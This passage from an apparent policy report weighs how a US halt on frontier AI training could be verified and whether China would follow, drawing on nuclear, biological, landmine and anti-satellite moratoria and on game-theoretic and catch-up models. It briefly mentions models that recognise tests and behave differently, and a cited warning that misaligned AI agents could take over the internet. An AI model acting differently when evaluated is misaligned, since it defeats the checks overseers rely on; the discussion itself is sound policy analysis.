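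Capability thresholds are no easier to check than safety cases. Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that could prove which model a developer had tested without exposing the model's contents. China would still have to know that the developer had submitted its strongest model, and that the model had not behaved differently because it recognised the test. Scher notes that evaluators have no techniques that remain reliable when a model knows it is being tested.

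Research caps are easier to quantify, though not as easy as they first appear. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research, and that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a million H100 equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them. At 10^15 operations per second each, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about two days. China would also have to trust an American auditor or send its own.

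A cap of zero avoids some of these difficulties, because inspectors would only have to check whether any capabilities research was going on, not measure how much, though they would still have to recognise it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them internationally. That order would give auditors some practice on American companies before they dealt with a rival state.

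### What checking gives away

States sometimes refuse checks that would work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that an arms agreement requires enough transparency for each side to see whether the other is cheating, but that this transparency can also expose secrets that make a state easier to attack or overtake. The two sides can agree only if some level of access would reassure one without making the other insecure.

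American spies worked undercover on the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s, officials told the New York Times in 1999. Someone inspecting AI facilities could similarly learn how a laboratory trains its models, or where to aim a missile. Scher and colleagues argue that one advantage of gathering chips into declared sites is that other countries could disable them more easily if a state broke the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a state might refuse to register its chips for that reason.

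At most laboratories, counting chips and checking their logs would probably require less access than reviewing a safety case. The United States might therefore allow Chinese inspectors to check chips and logs but not to review safety cases, which would show them where a model's safeguards fail and so help China attack it.

Checking that a chip is switched off requires very little access. The draft treaty relies on this by requiring operators to turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. A complete halt may therefore be easier to verify than a partial one, although it would mean giving up far more. IFP, which wants people to keep benefiting from AI, warns that without better verification technology "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Better technology would reduce the access inspectors need, and so make more agreements possible.

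### What could a Chinese analyst establish in six months?

Suppose the United States halts on January 1 and admits no foreign inspectors, and an analyst in Beijing has to report by the end of June whether American laboratories have really stopped training stronger models. Satellite images show where the largest data centers are and that they are still busy, but serving customers would keep them busy too. Job advertisements and chip orders offer some hints. What else the analyst can learn depends on the kind of halt.

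| What the analyst asks | Ban above 10^25 operations | Ban on "superintelligence" without a number | Confidential safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What would break the rule?** | Any run above the number | Experts disagree | Any run without approval |
| **Could large training runs lawfully resume unannounced?** | No, the law would have to change first | Yes, if officials consider the new models less than superintelligent | Yes, if the agency approves an application |
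| **What would a leaked training log prove?** | A violation, if it shows more than 10^25 operations | That training continues, but not that it is illegal | That training continues, but not whether the agency approved it |

Suppose six months pass without a leak. Suppose also that the analyst starts out 50% confident that training has stopped, whatever the form of the halt, so that we can set aside what each law signals about American intentions. If laboratories were secretly breaking a clear numerical ban, many employees would know they were committing a crime, so the analyst puts the chance of a leak within six months at 60%. Under either of the other rules, the analyst puts it at only 20%, because employees could easily believe their work was legal.

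By Bayes' rule, six months without a leak raise the analyst's belief to 71% under the numerical ban and to 56% under the others. The numerical ban would just pass the two-thirds mark that the rival needed in the assurance game, but it would fall short if the chance of a leak were 50% or lower. For a small government project with carefully chosen staff and its own data center, that chance might well be only 20%, which would leave the analyst at 56% even under the numerical ban.

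Inspectors would affect the analyst's belief that training has stopped much more than the wording of the law would. If they had a 90% chance of discovering a large training run within six months, finding none in that time would raise that belief to 91%. They could find one equally well under a safety standard, since a run uses chips in the same way whether or not an agency has approved it. But the US administration would find it harder to explain to Congress why Chinese inspectors should enter American data centers to check a domestic safety rule that is not officially a halt.

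## What happened when states announced halts openly?

Governments have openly halted weapons work several times since the Second World War, and six of these cases are the closest precedents for an open AI halt. Three concern nuclear tests, and the others concern biological weapons, landmine exports and anti-satellite missiles. During its nuclear test halt, the Soviet Union let foreign scientists in to check in 1986, although the United States had agreed to nothing in return. Across the six cases, some rivals stopped too and some carried on as before. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own program.

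### Three years without nuclear tests

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced it was stopping its tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the political pressure this put on Washington. President Dwight Eisenhower was interested in a halt, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, and nobody was sure how to detect cheating.

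Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer to study detection. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. Treaty talks were to open on October 31. All three countries, including the Soviet Union, which had supposedly stopped in March, ran a last round of tests in September and October.

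Each government halted by executive decision, and none of them admitted inspectors. American negotiators usually asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Soviet negotiators would accept about three at most. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Time reported that Eisenhower overruled the Pentagon and the commission in 1959 to extend the American halt by two months. At the end of that year he declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. After that, the moratorium lasted mainly because neither side wanted to break it first.

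On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it carried out the first new test two days later. This was a breakout, a sudden or secret return to halted work. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The United States answered with a small underground test on September 15, but Kennedy waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere.

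In 1961 the Soviet Union conducted 59 tests and the United States ten, according to Cortright's *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (2025). One of the Soviet bombs, at about 50 megatons, was the largest ever exploded. The moratorium had stopped superpower tests for nearly three years, but when it ended, the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, gained a lead of several months.

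### Gorbachev's halt and the American seismologists

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. When Gorbachev extended the halt a year later, the State Department repeated that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

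Western officials had some reason for suspicion. NATO believed the Soviet Union had already carried out the tests it needed for two new missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. FBIS Trends (1986), an American government analysis of foreign broadcasts, concluded that Gorbachev's speech on the extension seemed designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But it also noted that he went to unusual lengths to justify the halt to the Soviet public, a sign that the halt was doing him some political harm at home.

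Gorbachev then made a practical concession by letting foreign scientists take seismic measurements near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. According to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague in October 1985 that foreigners could set up seismometers around the site. The following May, the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Despite strong opposition in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the site by July.

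On August 8, 1986, Representative Ed Markey showed their first seismogram on the House floor. The House voted, 234 to 155 by Cortright's count, to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet halt continued. The Senate did not agree and rejected similar measures in 1987 and 1988. Two of the people who give this account helped organise the visit and naturally think it mattered, but the timing supports them.

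In a secret 1986 memo to the Soviet leadership, signatories including the foreign and defence ministers proposed ending the Soviet testing halt, but only after the first American test of 1987 (*Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, Wilson Center Digital Archive). They counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. To keep the goodwill the halt had earned, they wanted to test no more often than before it. They also wanted to offer to stop again whenever the United States did.

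The Soviet halt on nuclear tests lasted more than 18 months, but the American government never matched it. Both countries tested in February 1987. By September the Soviet Union had held 16 tests since the halt, and the two governments had agreed to begin full negotiations by December 1 on ending nuclear tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported the 16th test and the agreement on the same day.

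### The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell law

The next Soviet halt owed more to protest in Kazakhstan than to diplomacy. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) recounts that an underground test leaked radioactivity in February 1989, and public anger then forced the site to close. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, in the Arctic. A year later Gorbachev announced another moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin extended after the Soviet Union collapsed. France stopped testing in April 1992.

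Congress acted only after both had stopped. President George H. W. Bush opposed a moratorium, so its sponsors attached it to a spending bill that funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The Senate passed the moratorium by 68 votes to 26, with 17 Republicans voting for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Bush reluctantly signed the bill on October 2, 1992.

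The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment stopped American nuclear tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 tests, for narrow purposes of safety and reliability, before a complete ban at the end of September 1996. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the ban holds "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". This is a snapback clause, which ends a halt automatically if others break theirs. The law also bound Britain in practice, because Britain had no test site of its own and used the one in Nevada.

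In 1993 the weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests, but Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was not convinced that they needed any. As von Hippel remembers it, one laboratory director then offered in effect to agree with her if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The Clinton administration later protected a budget of at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, much of it for the computers and lasers that replaced tests. On July 3 Clinton (1993) extended the moratorium "as long as no other nation tests" and said that if another nation tested, he would have the Energy Department prepare new tests.

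China put this to the test within about three months. American satellites spotted preparations in September, and in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), O'Leary urged the president to reinforce his commitment to the moratorium. China exploded its device on October 5. Clinton then ordered the department to prepare for possible tests the next year, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993). Twenty-four senators from both parties asked him not to test, according to the South China Morning Post, and he never did. Von Hippel, by then working at the White House, had argued that an American test would lead Russia and Britain to test too, and would undermine efforts to renew the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

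China kept testing nuclear weapons between October 1993 and July 1996. Medalia (2002), in *Nuclear Weapons*, lists seven Chinese tests in that period, while von Hippel counts eight. The Chinese government pointed out that it had conducted 39 tests to America's 1,054, and promised to stop once a test ban treaty took effect. France broke its own moratorium in September 1995 and held six tests in under five months before stopping. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996) regretted China's last test, on July 29, and welcomed the moratorium that China began the next day. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996.

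The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear tests since it opened for signature. The treaty's monitoring network has 321 stations.

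Even that network does not settle every doubt. American officials have accused Russia of experiments with very small nuclear yields, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that Russia can improve its weapons this way while the United States forgoes the same benefit. On September 30, 2026, the agency that runs the American nuclear stockpile set off conventional explosives in an underground tunnel in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The explosion mimicked a "decoupled" test, in which a cavity muffles the shock. China is alleged to conduct such tests secretly (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The following week, the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

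### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, as Tucker and Mahan (2009) describe in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. On November 25, 1969, after a review of about six months, President Nixon renounced the American weapons by executive decision, without asking for anything in return. The United States gave up fairly little, because its planners doubted that biological weapons were much use in battle and it kept its nuclear weapons.

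The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing and producing germs for warfare, and became one of the treaty's three official custodians. The convention did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their research on such weapons, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Much of it took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines.

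Outsiders had hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. But Western governments had little idea of the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

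The American halt was genuine, public and unconditional, but some of the people it might have reassured didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Proving them wrong would have been hard, because a laboratory that studies anthrax for defence looks much like one that studies it for attack.

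### Landmine exports and anti-satellite tests

Three weeks after he signed the testing law, Bush signed a one-year ban on exporting antipersonnel landmines, which Congress renewed several times. *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*, from Senator Leahy's office, calls it the first law by any government to prohibit such exports. The United States had exported more than 5.6 million mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992, by Human Rights Watch's count. Outsiders could check the ban reasonably well, since every export needs a foreign buyer and deminers can often tell who made the mines they dig up.

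Other countries followed within a few years. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject in 1993, and France, Germany, Spain, Israel, South Africa and Argentina were among those that stopped their exports, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines*. Belgium also outlawed production and use. Russia adopted a three-year export halt that covered only mines that do not self-destruct, according to the ICRC's *Moratoria on exports of antipersonnel mines as of March 1996* (1996).

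In 1997 many of these countries signed a treaty banning the mines altogether, and it had 161 members by 2014, as Leahy (2014) told the Senate in *Mine Ban Treaty*. Russia, China and the United States did not join. According to a U.S. Congress report, the Clinton administration had argued that the major producers would negotiate only in a forum that decided by consensus, where each could block the result.

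The pattern was similar in space. In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The executive made this promise voluntarily, five months after a Russian test scattered debris in orbit. Breaking it would be conspicuous because ground radars can track the debris from a test.

Canada joined in May 2022, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had followed by the end of October (Arms Control Association 2022, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*). The number of countries that joined later reached 34 (Stimson Center, *Shifting Out of Neutral*). None of them had ever destroyed a satellite in this way. The only other states that had, Russia, China and India, did not join. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to nine in December 2022, Russia and China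 voted against it and India abstained (SpaceNews 2023).

The promise did not slow the wider competition in space. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) finds that several countries sped up their offensive and defensive space programmes in 2025, beginning with an American plan to put interceptors in orbit.

### The six cases compared

| Halt | Form and conditions | Could outsiders check it? | What others did, and when |
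|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear tests, 1958–61** | Executive decisions. The American halt depended on the others | Large tests yes, small underground ones less reliably | The United States and Britain joined seven months after the Soviet announcement. The Soviet Union resumed in the third year |
| **Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87** | Executive decision, extended several times | Yes, with American seismologists near the site after 11 months | The United States kept testing and did not halt until 1992 |
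| **American nuclear tests, since 1992** | Statute with a snapback clause, then presidential policy | Yes, except for very small tests | Russia and France had already stopped. China tested until 1996, and France resumed briefly |
| **American biological weapons, 1969** | Executive decision, unconditional | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme |
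| **American landmine exports, 1992** | Statute, renewed several times | Fairly well | Several exporters stopped within about three years. Russia adopted a limited halt by 1996 |
| **American anti-satellite tests, 2022** | Executive pledge, covering destructive tests only | Yes, because debris is visible | Six countries joined within about six months and 34 in all. Russia, China and India did not |

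### Did the announcements make rivals stop?

Moniz (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, credits the 1992 testing law with prompting other countries to stop testing, but the dates do not fit this very well. When Bush signed the law, neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had tested for almost two years, and France had stopped six months earlier. The Independent reported at the time that the American restriction mirrored moratoria already in place in Russia and France. China took nearly four more years to stop and tied its decision to a treaty.

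It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the law kept American tests from disrupting the treaty talks. When some senators wanted to loosen the law in 1996, the administration warned that doing so might derail the negotiations, according to the Congressional Record. If the United States had conducted its 15 permitted tests, China and France would have had a ready excuse to continue testing.

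The strongest evidence that an announcement changed a rival's policy comes from the Soviet halts. In 1958 the Eisenhower administration moved from deadlock to an offer in under five months, partly because the Soviet announcement had embarrassed it. Gorbachev's 1985 halt did not persuade Reagan, but it greatly helped the American campaign against testing. According to Cortright, a petition for a joint moratorium collected more than a million signatures in three months. The campaign led to the House votes and eventually to the 1992 law. However, Cortright sympathises with the campaign, and the Cold War had ended by 1992, which may explain the law better than Gorbachev's halt does.

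If Gorbachev's halt worked, it worked through an elected legislature that could cut off funding against a president's wishes. China has no such legislature to respond to an American AI halt. Chinese scientists and officials might argue for matching it, much as Velikhov argued for openness in Moscow, but they would have to persuade the leadership.

The states that responded fastest already wanted to stop or had little to give up. Canada lost almost nothing by promising not to destroy satellites. Its promise may help to build a norm, but Chinese leaders would still decide what to do with their anti-satellite missiles for their own reasons. An AI halt could similarly attract dozens of countries with no frontier laboratories without changing the race between the two leading countries.

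### Did rivals speed up?

The United States apparently did not use Gorbachev's halt to race ahead, but tested about as often as it would have anyway. Its 23 tests in 16 months amount to about 17 a year, compared with about 18 a year from 1982 to 1984.

China did speed up its nuclear testing in the 1990s. It held 38 tests in the 29 years before October 1993, or about 1.3 a year, and then seven in less than three years, or about 2.5 a year. China expected a treaty soon and wanted to finish its work first, so the American halt was probably not the reason. In 1995 France also hurried to finish testing before the treaty, and in the autumn of 1958 all three nuclear powers of the time hurried to test before a halt. Negotiators who schedule a halt to start months later should expect a similar rush. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would avoid this for American developers by starting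 at once, although Chinese developers could still hurry to finish before any agreement applied to them.

The Soviet biological programme is the only one of the six cases in which a rival greatly expanded the work that the other side had given up. Soviet officials may have been exploiting the American halt, since a state that cheats alone faces no competition. Alibek's account suggests they may instead have sincerely believed that the American programme had continued in secret and that they were keeping up in a race. If so, better proof of the halt might have restrained some of them. Advances in genetics and the lack of inspections gave them further reasons to continue, so they might have expanded the programme even if Nixon had never announced the halt.

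The danger in the nuclear testing moratorium came when the Soviet Union ended it in 1961. The Soviet Union had prepared its tests while both sides were still observing the moratorium, and the United States took about eight months to resume atmospheric testing. The delay did the United States limited harm because it already had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that fell eight months behind in AI might have nothing comparable to protect it.

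### Did laws do better than executive decisions?

The American nuclear testing halt began with a statute and has lasted 34 years, but it is weaker evidence for legislation than it seems. The statute has forbidden tests for only about 28 of those 410 months, or 7%. It did so for nine months from October 1992, and again from the end of September 1996 until India tested in May 1998, which triggered the snapback clause and lifted the ban. For the rest of the period the law allowed tests, at first under strict conditions, and presidents chose not to hold any. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) accordingly describes the moratorium as voluntary.

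The presidents held back because a general halt helps to preserve the United States' lead. The country has held far more tests than any other and has excellent computer simulations. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, that if it resumed testing, others would follow and catch up. That motive may no longer be enough. President Trump said in 2025 that the United States would test, although his energy secretary said it was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time". In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called American statements about preparing for tests a threat to the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

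The law still imposed a halt on a president who did not want one and made his successor go to Congress before holding any of the permitted tests, neither of which an executive decision could have done. When China tested in 1993, the requirement to go to Congress gave 24 senators an opening to object while Clinton was still deciding.

Landmines offer a closer comparison. Congress kept renewing its export ban through several presidencies, while the executive policy on producing and acquiring mines changed with the president. The Obama administration restricted both in 2014, and the White House cancelled that policy in January 2020, as FCNL describes. The export ban did not stop the Biden administration from deciding in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine for use in the war.

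None of this shows that foreign governments find a statute more believable. China tested while the American law was in force, just as the United States had tested during Gorbachev's executive halt. Both statutes were also American and dated from the same month, just after the Cold War, when almost any form of arms control had good prospects.

### Few cases, and mostly cheap ones

Six cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they probably aren't typical. Governments tend to announce a halt when they give up little by stopping. The Soviet Union may have finished its important tests before August 1985. The United States had exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices before Congress stopped its testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* rates the kind of test given up in the 2022 promise as having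 little value. Governments that considered a halt that would have made them give up more, and decided against it, have mostly left no announcement to study.

Halts that give up little are less convincing, as signalling theory predicts, so this bias may lead the record to understate how well a halt with a greater sacrifice would persuade a rival. The record may also understate the danger that a rival will race ahead, because a rival gains little by doing so in something the halting state no longer needs. It also cannot show whether declaring a halt works better than imposing one through an impossible standard, since all six halts were declared. The European crop moratorium is the nearest example of a halt imposed through a standard, but it concerned trade.

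AI is also worth far more money than mine exports were. At $30 each, near the top of the usual price range, all the mines the United States exported between 1969 and 1992 would have sold for $168 million. Anthropic alone was worth more than 5,000 times as much in 2026. Nuclear tests earned nobody a profit, and the government could win over the weapons laboratories by paying them to do other research. It would struggle to compensate AI developers and their investors in the same way, and would face similar pressure for as long as the halt lasted.

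The last difference is how quickly a state could break the halt. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to resume underground nuclear tests, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. A large idle data center is already built and could complete a forbidden training run in under two weeks.

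## Does an open halt invite rivals to race ahead?

American laboratories could resume training within weeks of a halt ending, but only from where they had stopped. By then, Chinese laboratories that had kept working would be closer, level or ahead. Many American officials oppose a halt for this reason, and proof that Beijing believed in the halt would not reassure them.

### The case against stopping alone

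Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American talks with China, voiced this objection in September 2026. He said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). A few days later, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk. He allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Fortune (2026) cites experts who see a similar problem among companies and think no single one can credibly slow down, because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

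Dario Amodei's version of this argument carries more weight because he wants a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce such risks. But he says pacing does not mean halting training, and the global part of his plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". In a ChinaTalk interview, he said the argument that China would "just jump ahead" if American laws slowed American companies was "absolutely correct".

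Some critics doubt that a small lead in AI matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so little. If they still matter, losing a few months' lead would hurt the United States much less than Bessent fears. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh them all, Bauschard adds, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

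### What a halt would change for China

A halt could speed China up in one way and slow it down in two. Racing could become more rewarding, because China could overtake an opponent that had stopped. But Chinese leaders could also relax, since they would no longer have to hurry to keep up. And Chinese laboratories could slow down without meaning to, because American laboratories would no longer supply new ideas and models to learn from.

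China could overtake the United States during an American halt without speeding up. If its laboratories already work as fast as their chips allow, the halt would not change their pace, but the United States would still lose its lead. Bessent's fear also covers this case, even though the halt would not have invited China to race.

### When trust stops helping

In the earlier assurance game, the rival got 4 points from mutual restraint and only 3 from racing alone, so it halted once it was more than two-thirds sure that the other side would too. Bessent would say that an unopposed lead in AI is worth far more than 3.

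Let *T* be the rival's payoff for racing alone and *p* the probability it gives to the other state halting. Racing yields 2 points if the other state races too, so it averages *Tp* + 2(1 − *p*), while halting still averages 4*p*. If *T* is below 4, halting is better only when *p* is greater than 2/(6 − *T*).

| Payoff for racing alone | How sure the rival must be before it halts |
|---|---|
| **3** | More than 67% |
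| **3.5** | More than 80% |
| **4** | Even certainty only makes it indifferent |
| **5** | No degree of certainty is enough |

If a rival gets 5 points by racing while the other state halts, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a rival certain of the halt would get only 4 points by stopping, so better signals or inspections cannot persuade it to stop. The open statute in the earlier example raised the rival's confidence in the halt to 81%, which is just enough to persuade it if racing gets 3.5 points, but not if it gets 4.

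The payoff from racing ahead depends partly on how dangerous the rival thinks its own AI would be. Suppose Chinese leaders valued an unopposed lead at 5 points but saw a 40% chance that racing for it would end in a catastrophe that left them with nothing. The expected value of racing would then fall to 3 points, and the two sides would again be in an assurance game. Evidence that AI is hard to control might therefore do more to persuade China to halt than evidence that American laboratories have stopped work.

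### How long could a halted leader stay ahead?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has made the most detailed attempt to quantify the objection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that advance along the same scale. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

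The leader's monthly progress depends on how much its current AI speeds up research and on the square root of the computing power it devotes to research. Gan gives the follower two sources of progress:

*dF*ʙ/*dt* = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · *m*(*F*ʙ) + δ · (*F* − *F*ʙ)

Here *F* is the leader's capability and *F*ʙ is the follower's. The term before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at *a*, doubles every year as the follower adds chips, and gets a boost *m* from the follower's own AI. That boost grows tenfold as *F*ʙ rises from 0 to 1. The term after the plus sign is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. It closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month, about 10.6% in Gan's main case, and stops if the follower gets ahead.

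In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because the leader no longer produces anything new to copy. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and eventually has to rely on its own research.

If the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, the catch-up time simplifies to ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ, where *G* is the gap when the leader halts. For a six-month lead of 100 points to take 12 months to disappear, the follower must gain about 13.3 points from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research in the first month.

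| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| **3** | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| **6** | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| **9** | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| **12** | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower makes up more than two-thirds of the ground in the first six months, so most of the leader's safety margin disappears early.

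The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had chosen both by judgement, and then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. If both judgements are right, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's progress, but nobody has measured its share for China. In the simpler version of the model, keeping the 12 months but changing the lag to four months would raise diffusion's share to 94%, while changing it to eight months would lower it to 58%. With a six-month lag, Gan's full model gives a catch-up time of 7.6 months if diffusion supplies only 41% of the follower's progress, and six months if it supplies none.

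Gan also assumes that the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does. The model can therefore show what would be lost by halting against a determined rival, but not whether a halt would make the rival more determined.

A leader that falls behind during a halt can also regain its lead. In Gan's main case, the leader keeps adding chips during a halt, while the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same date and level of capability. If the leader halts for three years, the follower passes it after one, but the leader restarts with far more computing power and reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. Catching up would help little if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm. It also requires American data centers to keep growing, which the moratorium Sanders proposed in March would prevent.

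Slowing down threatens the leader's position much less than stopping does. In Gan's model, a leader at full speed puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, but about 0.86% is enough to avoid ever being overtaken. If it puts in only 0.5%, with a quarter of its computing power going to safety research, the follower passes it after about 20 months. A ban on all large training runs might forbid even this small amount of capability work. But a leader that kept only a minimal lead would have almost no time to react if the follower suddenly sped up.

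### Rules that backfire when the rival races

Gan then compares how several domestic rules perform when the follower keeps racing. The closest to a safety standard is a monthly risk ceiling, under which developers slow down just enough to keep the estimated chance of catastrophe below a fixed level. Another rule makes developers use older models for their research. Without a follower, these rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively, but they can raise it when the follower keeps racing.

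| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance of catastrophe if both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Races at full speed** | 80% | 99% |
| **Obeys a monthly risk ceiling** | 97% | 99% |
| **Uses older models for research** | 87% | 97% |
| **Halts for 12 months and does safety research** | 29% | 94% |
| **Halts for 12 months and only serves customers** | 71% | 96% |
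| **Puts 5% into capability research and 25% into safety throughout** | 41% | 86% |

A risk ceiling backfires because it hardly slows the leader at first, then holds it back near the top of the scale, where AI is most dangerous. The follower catches up, having done less safety research, and both have dangerous AI at the same time. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling.

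This is a real concern about safety standards that become strict only when models become dangerous. A standard that nobody could meet from the start would work more like the early halt in the table. But the finding that rules raise global risk appears only in the middle column, where Gan assumes that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other, for example by intervening. If both countries run to the end, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99% and the rule about older models lowers it slightly. The early halt also helps far less in that case.

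The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is also an input, taken from the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. In a slower takeoff, where the leader needs 36 months at full speed, the best unilateral pause would leave a 49% risk, compared with 29% in the main case. The comparison between the two 12-month halts is more useful than any single percentage. A halt that only moves chips from research to customers does little in the model, because knowledge of how to make AI safer then grows at only half its usual rate.

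### Nine times the computing power

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, is more optimistic. Parrack considers pacing that would limit research, for example by capping computing power, while companies continued to deploy AI. He accepts that this would be good for safety and asks whether American national security could withstand it. He argues that it could, because the United States' real advantage is in chips, where it has about nine times China's capacity.

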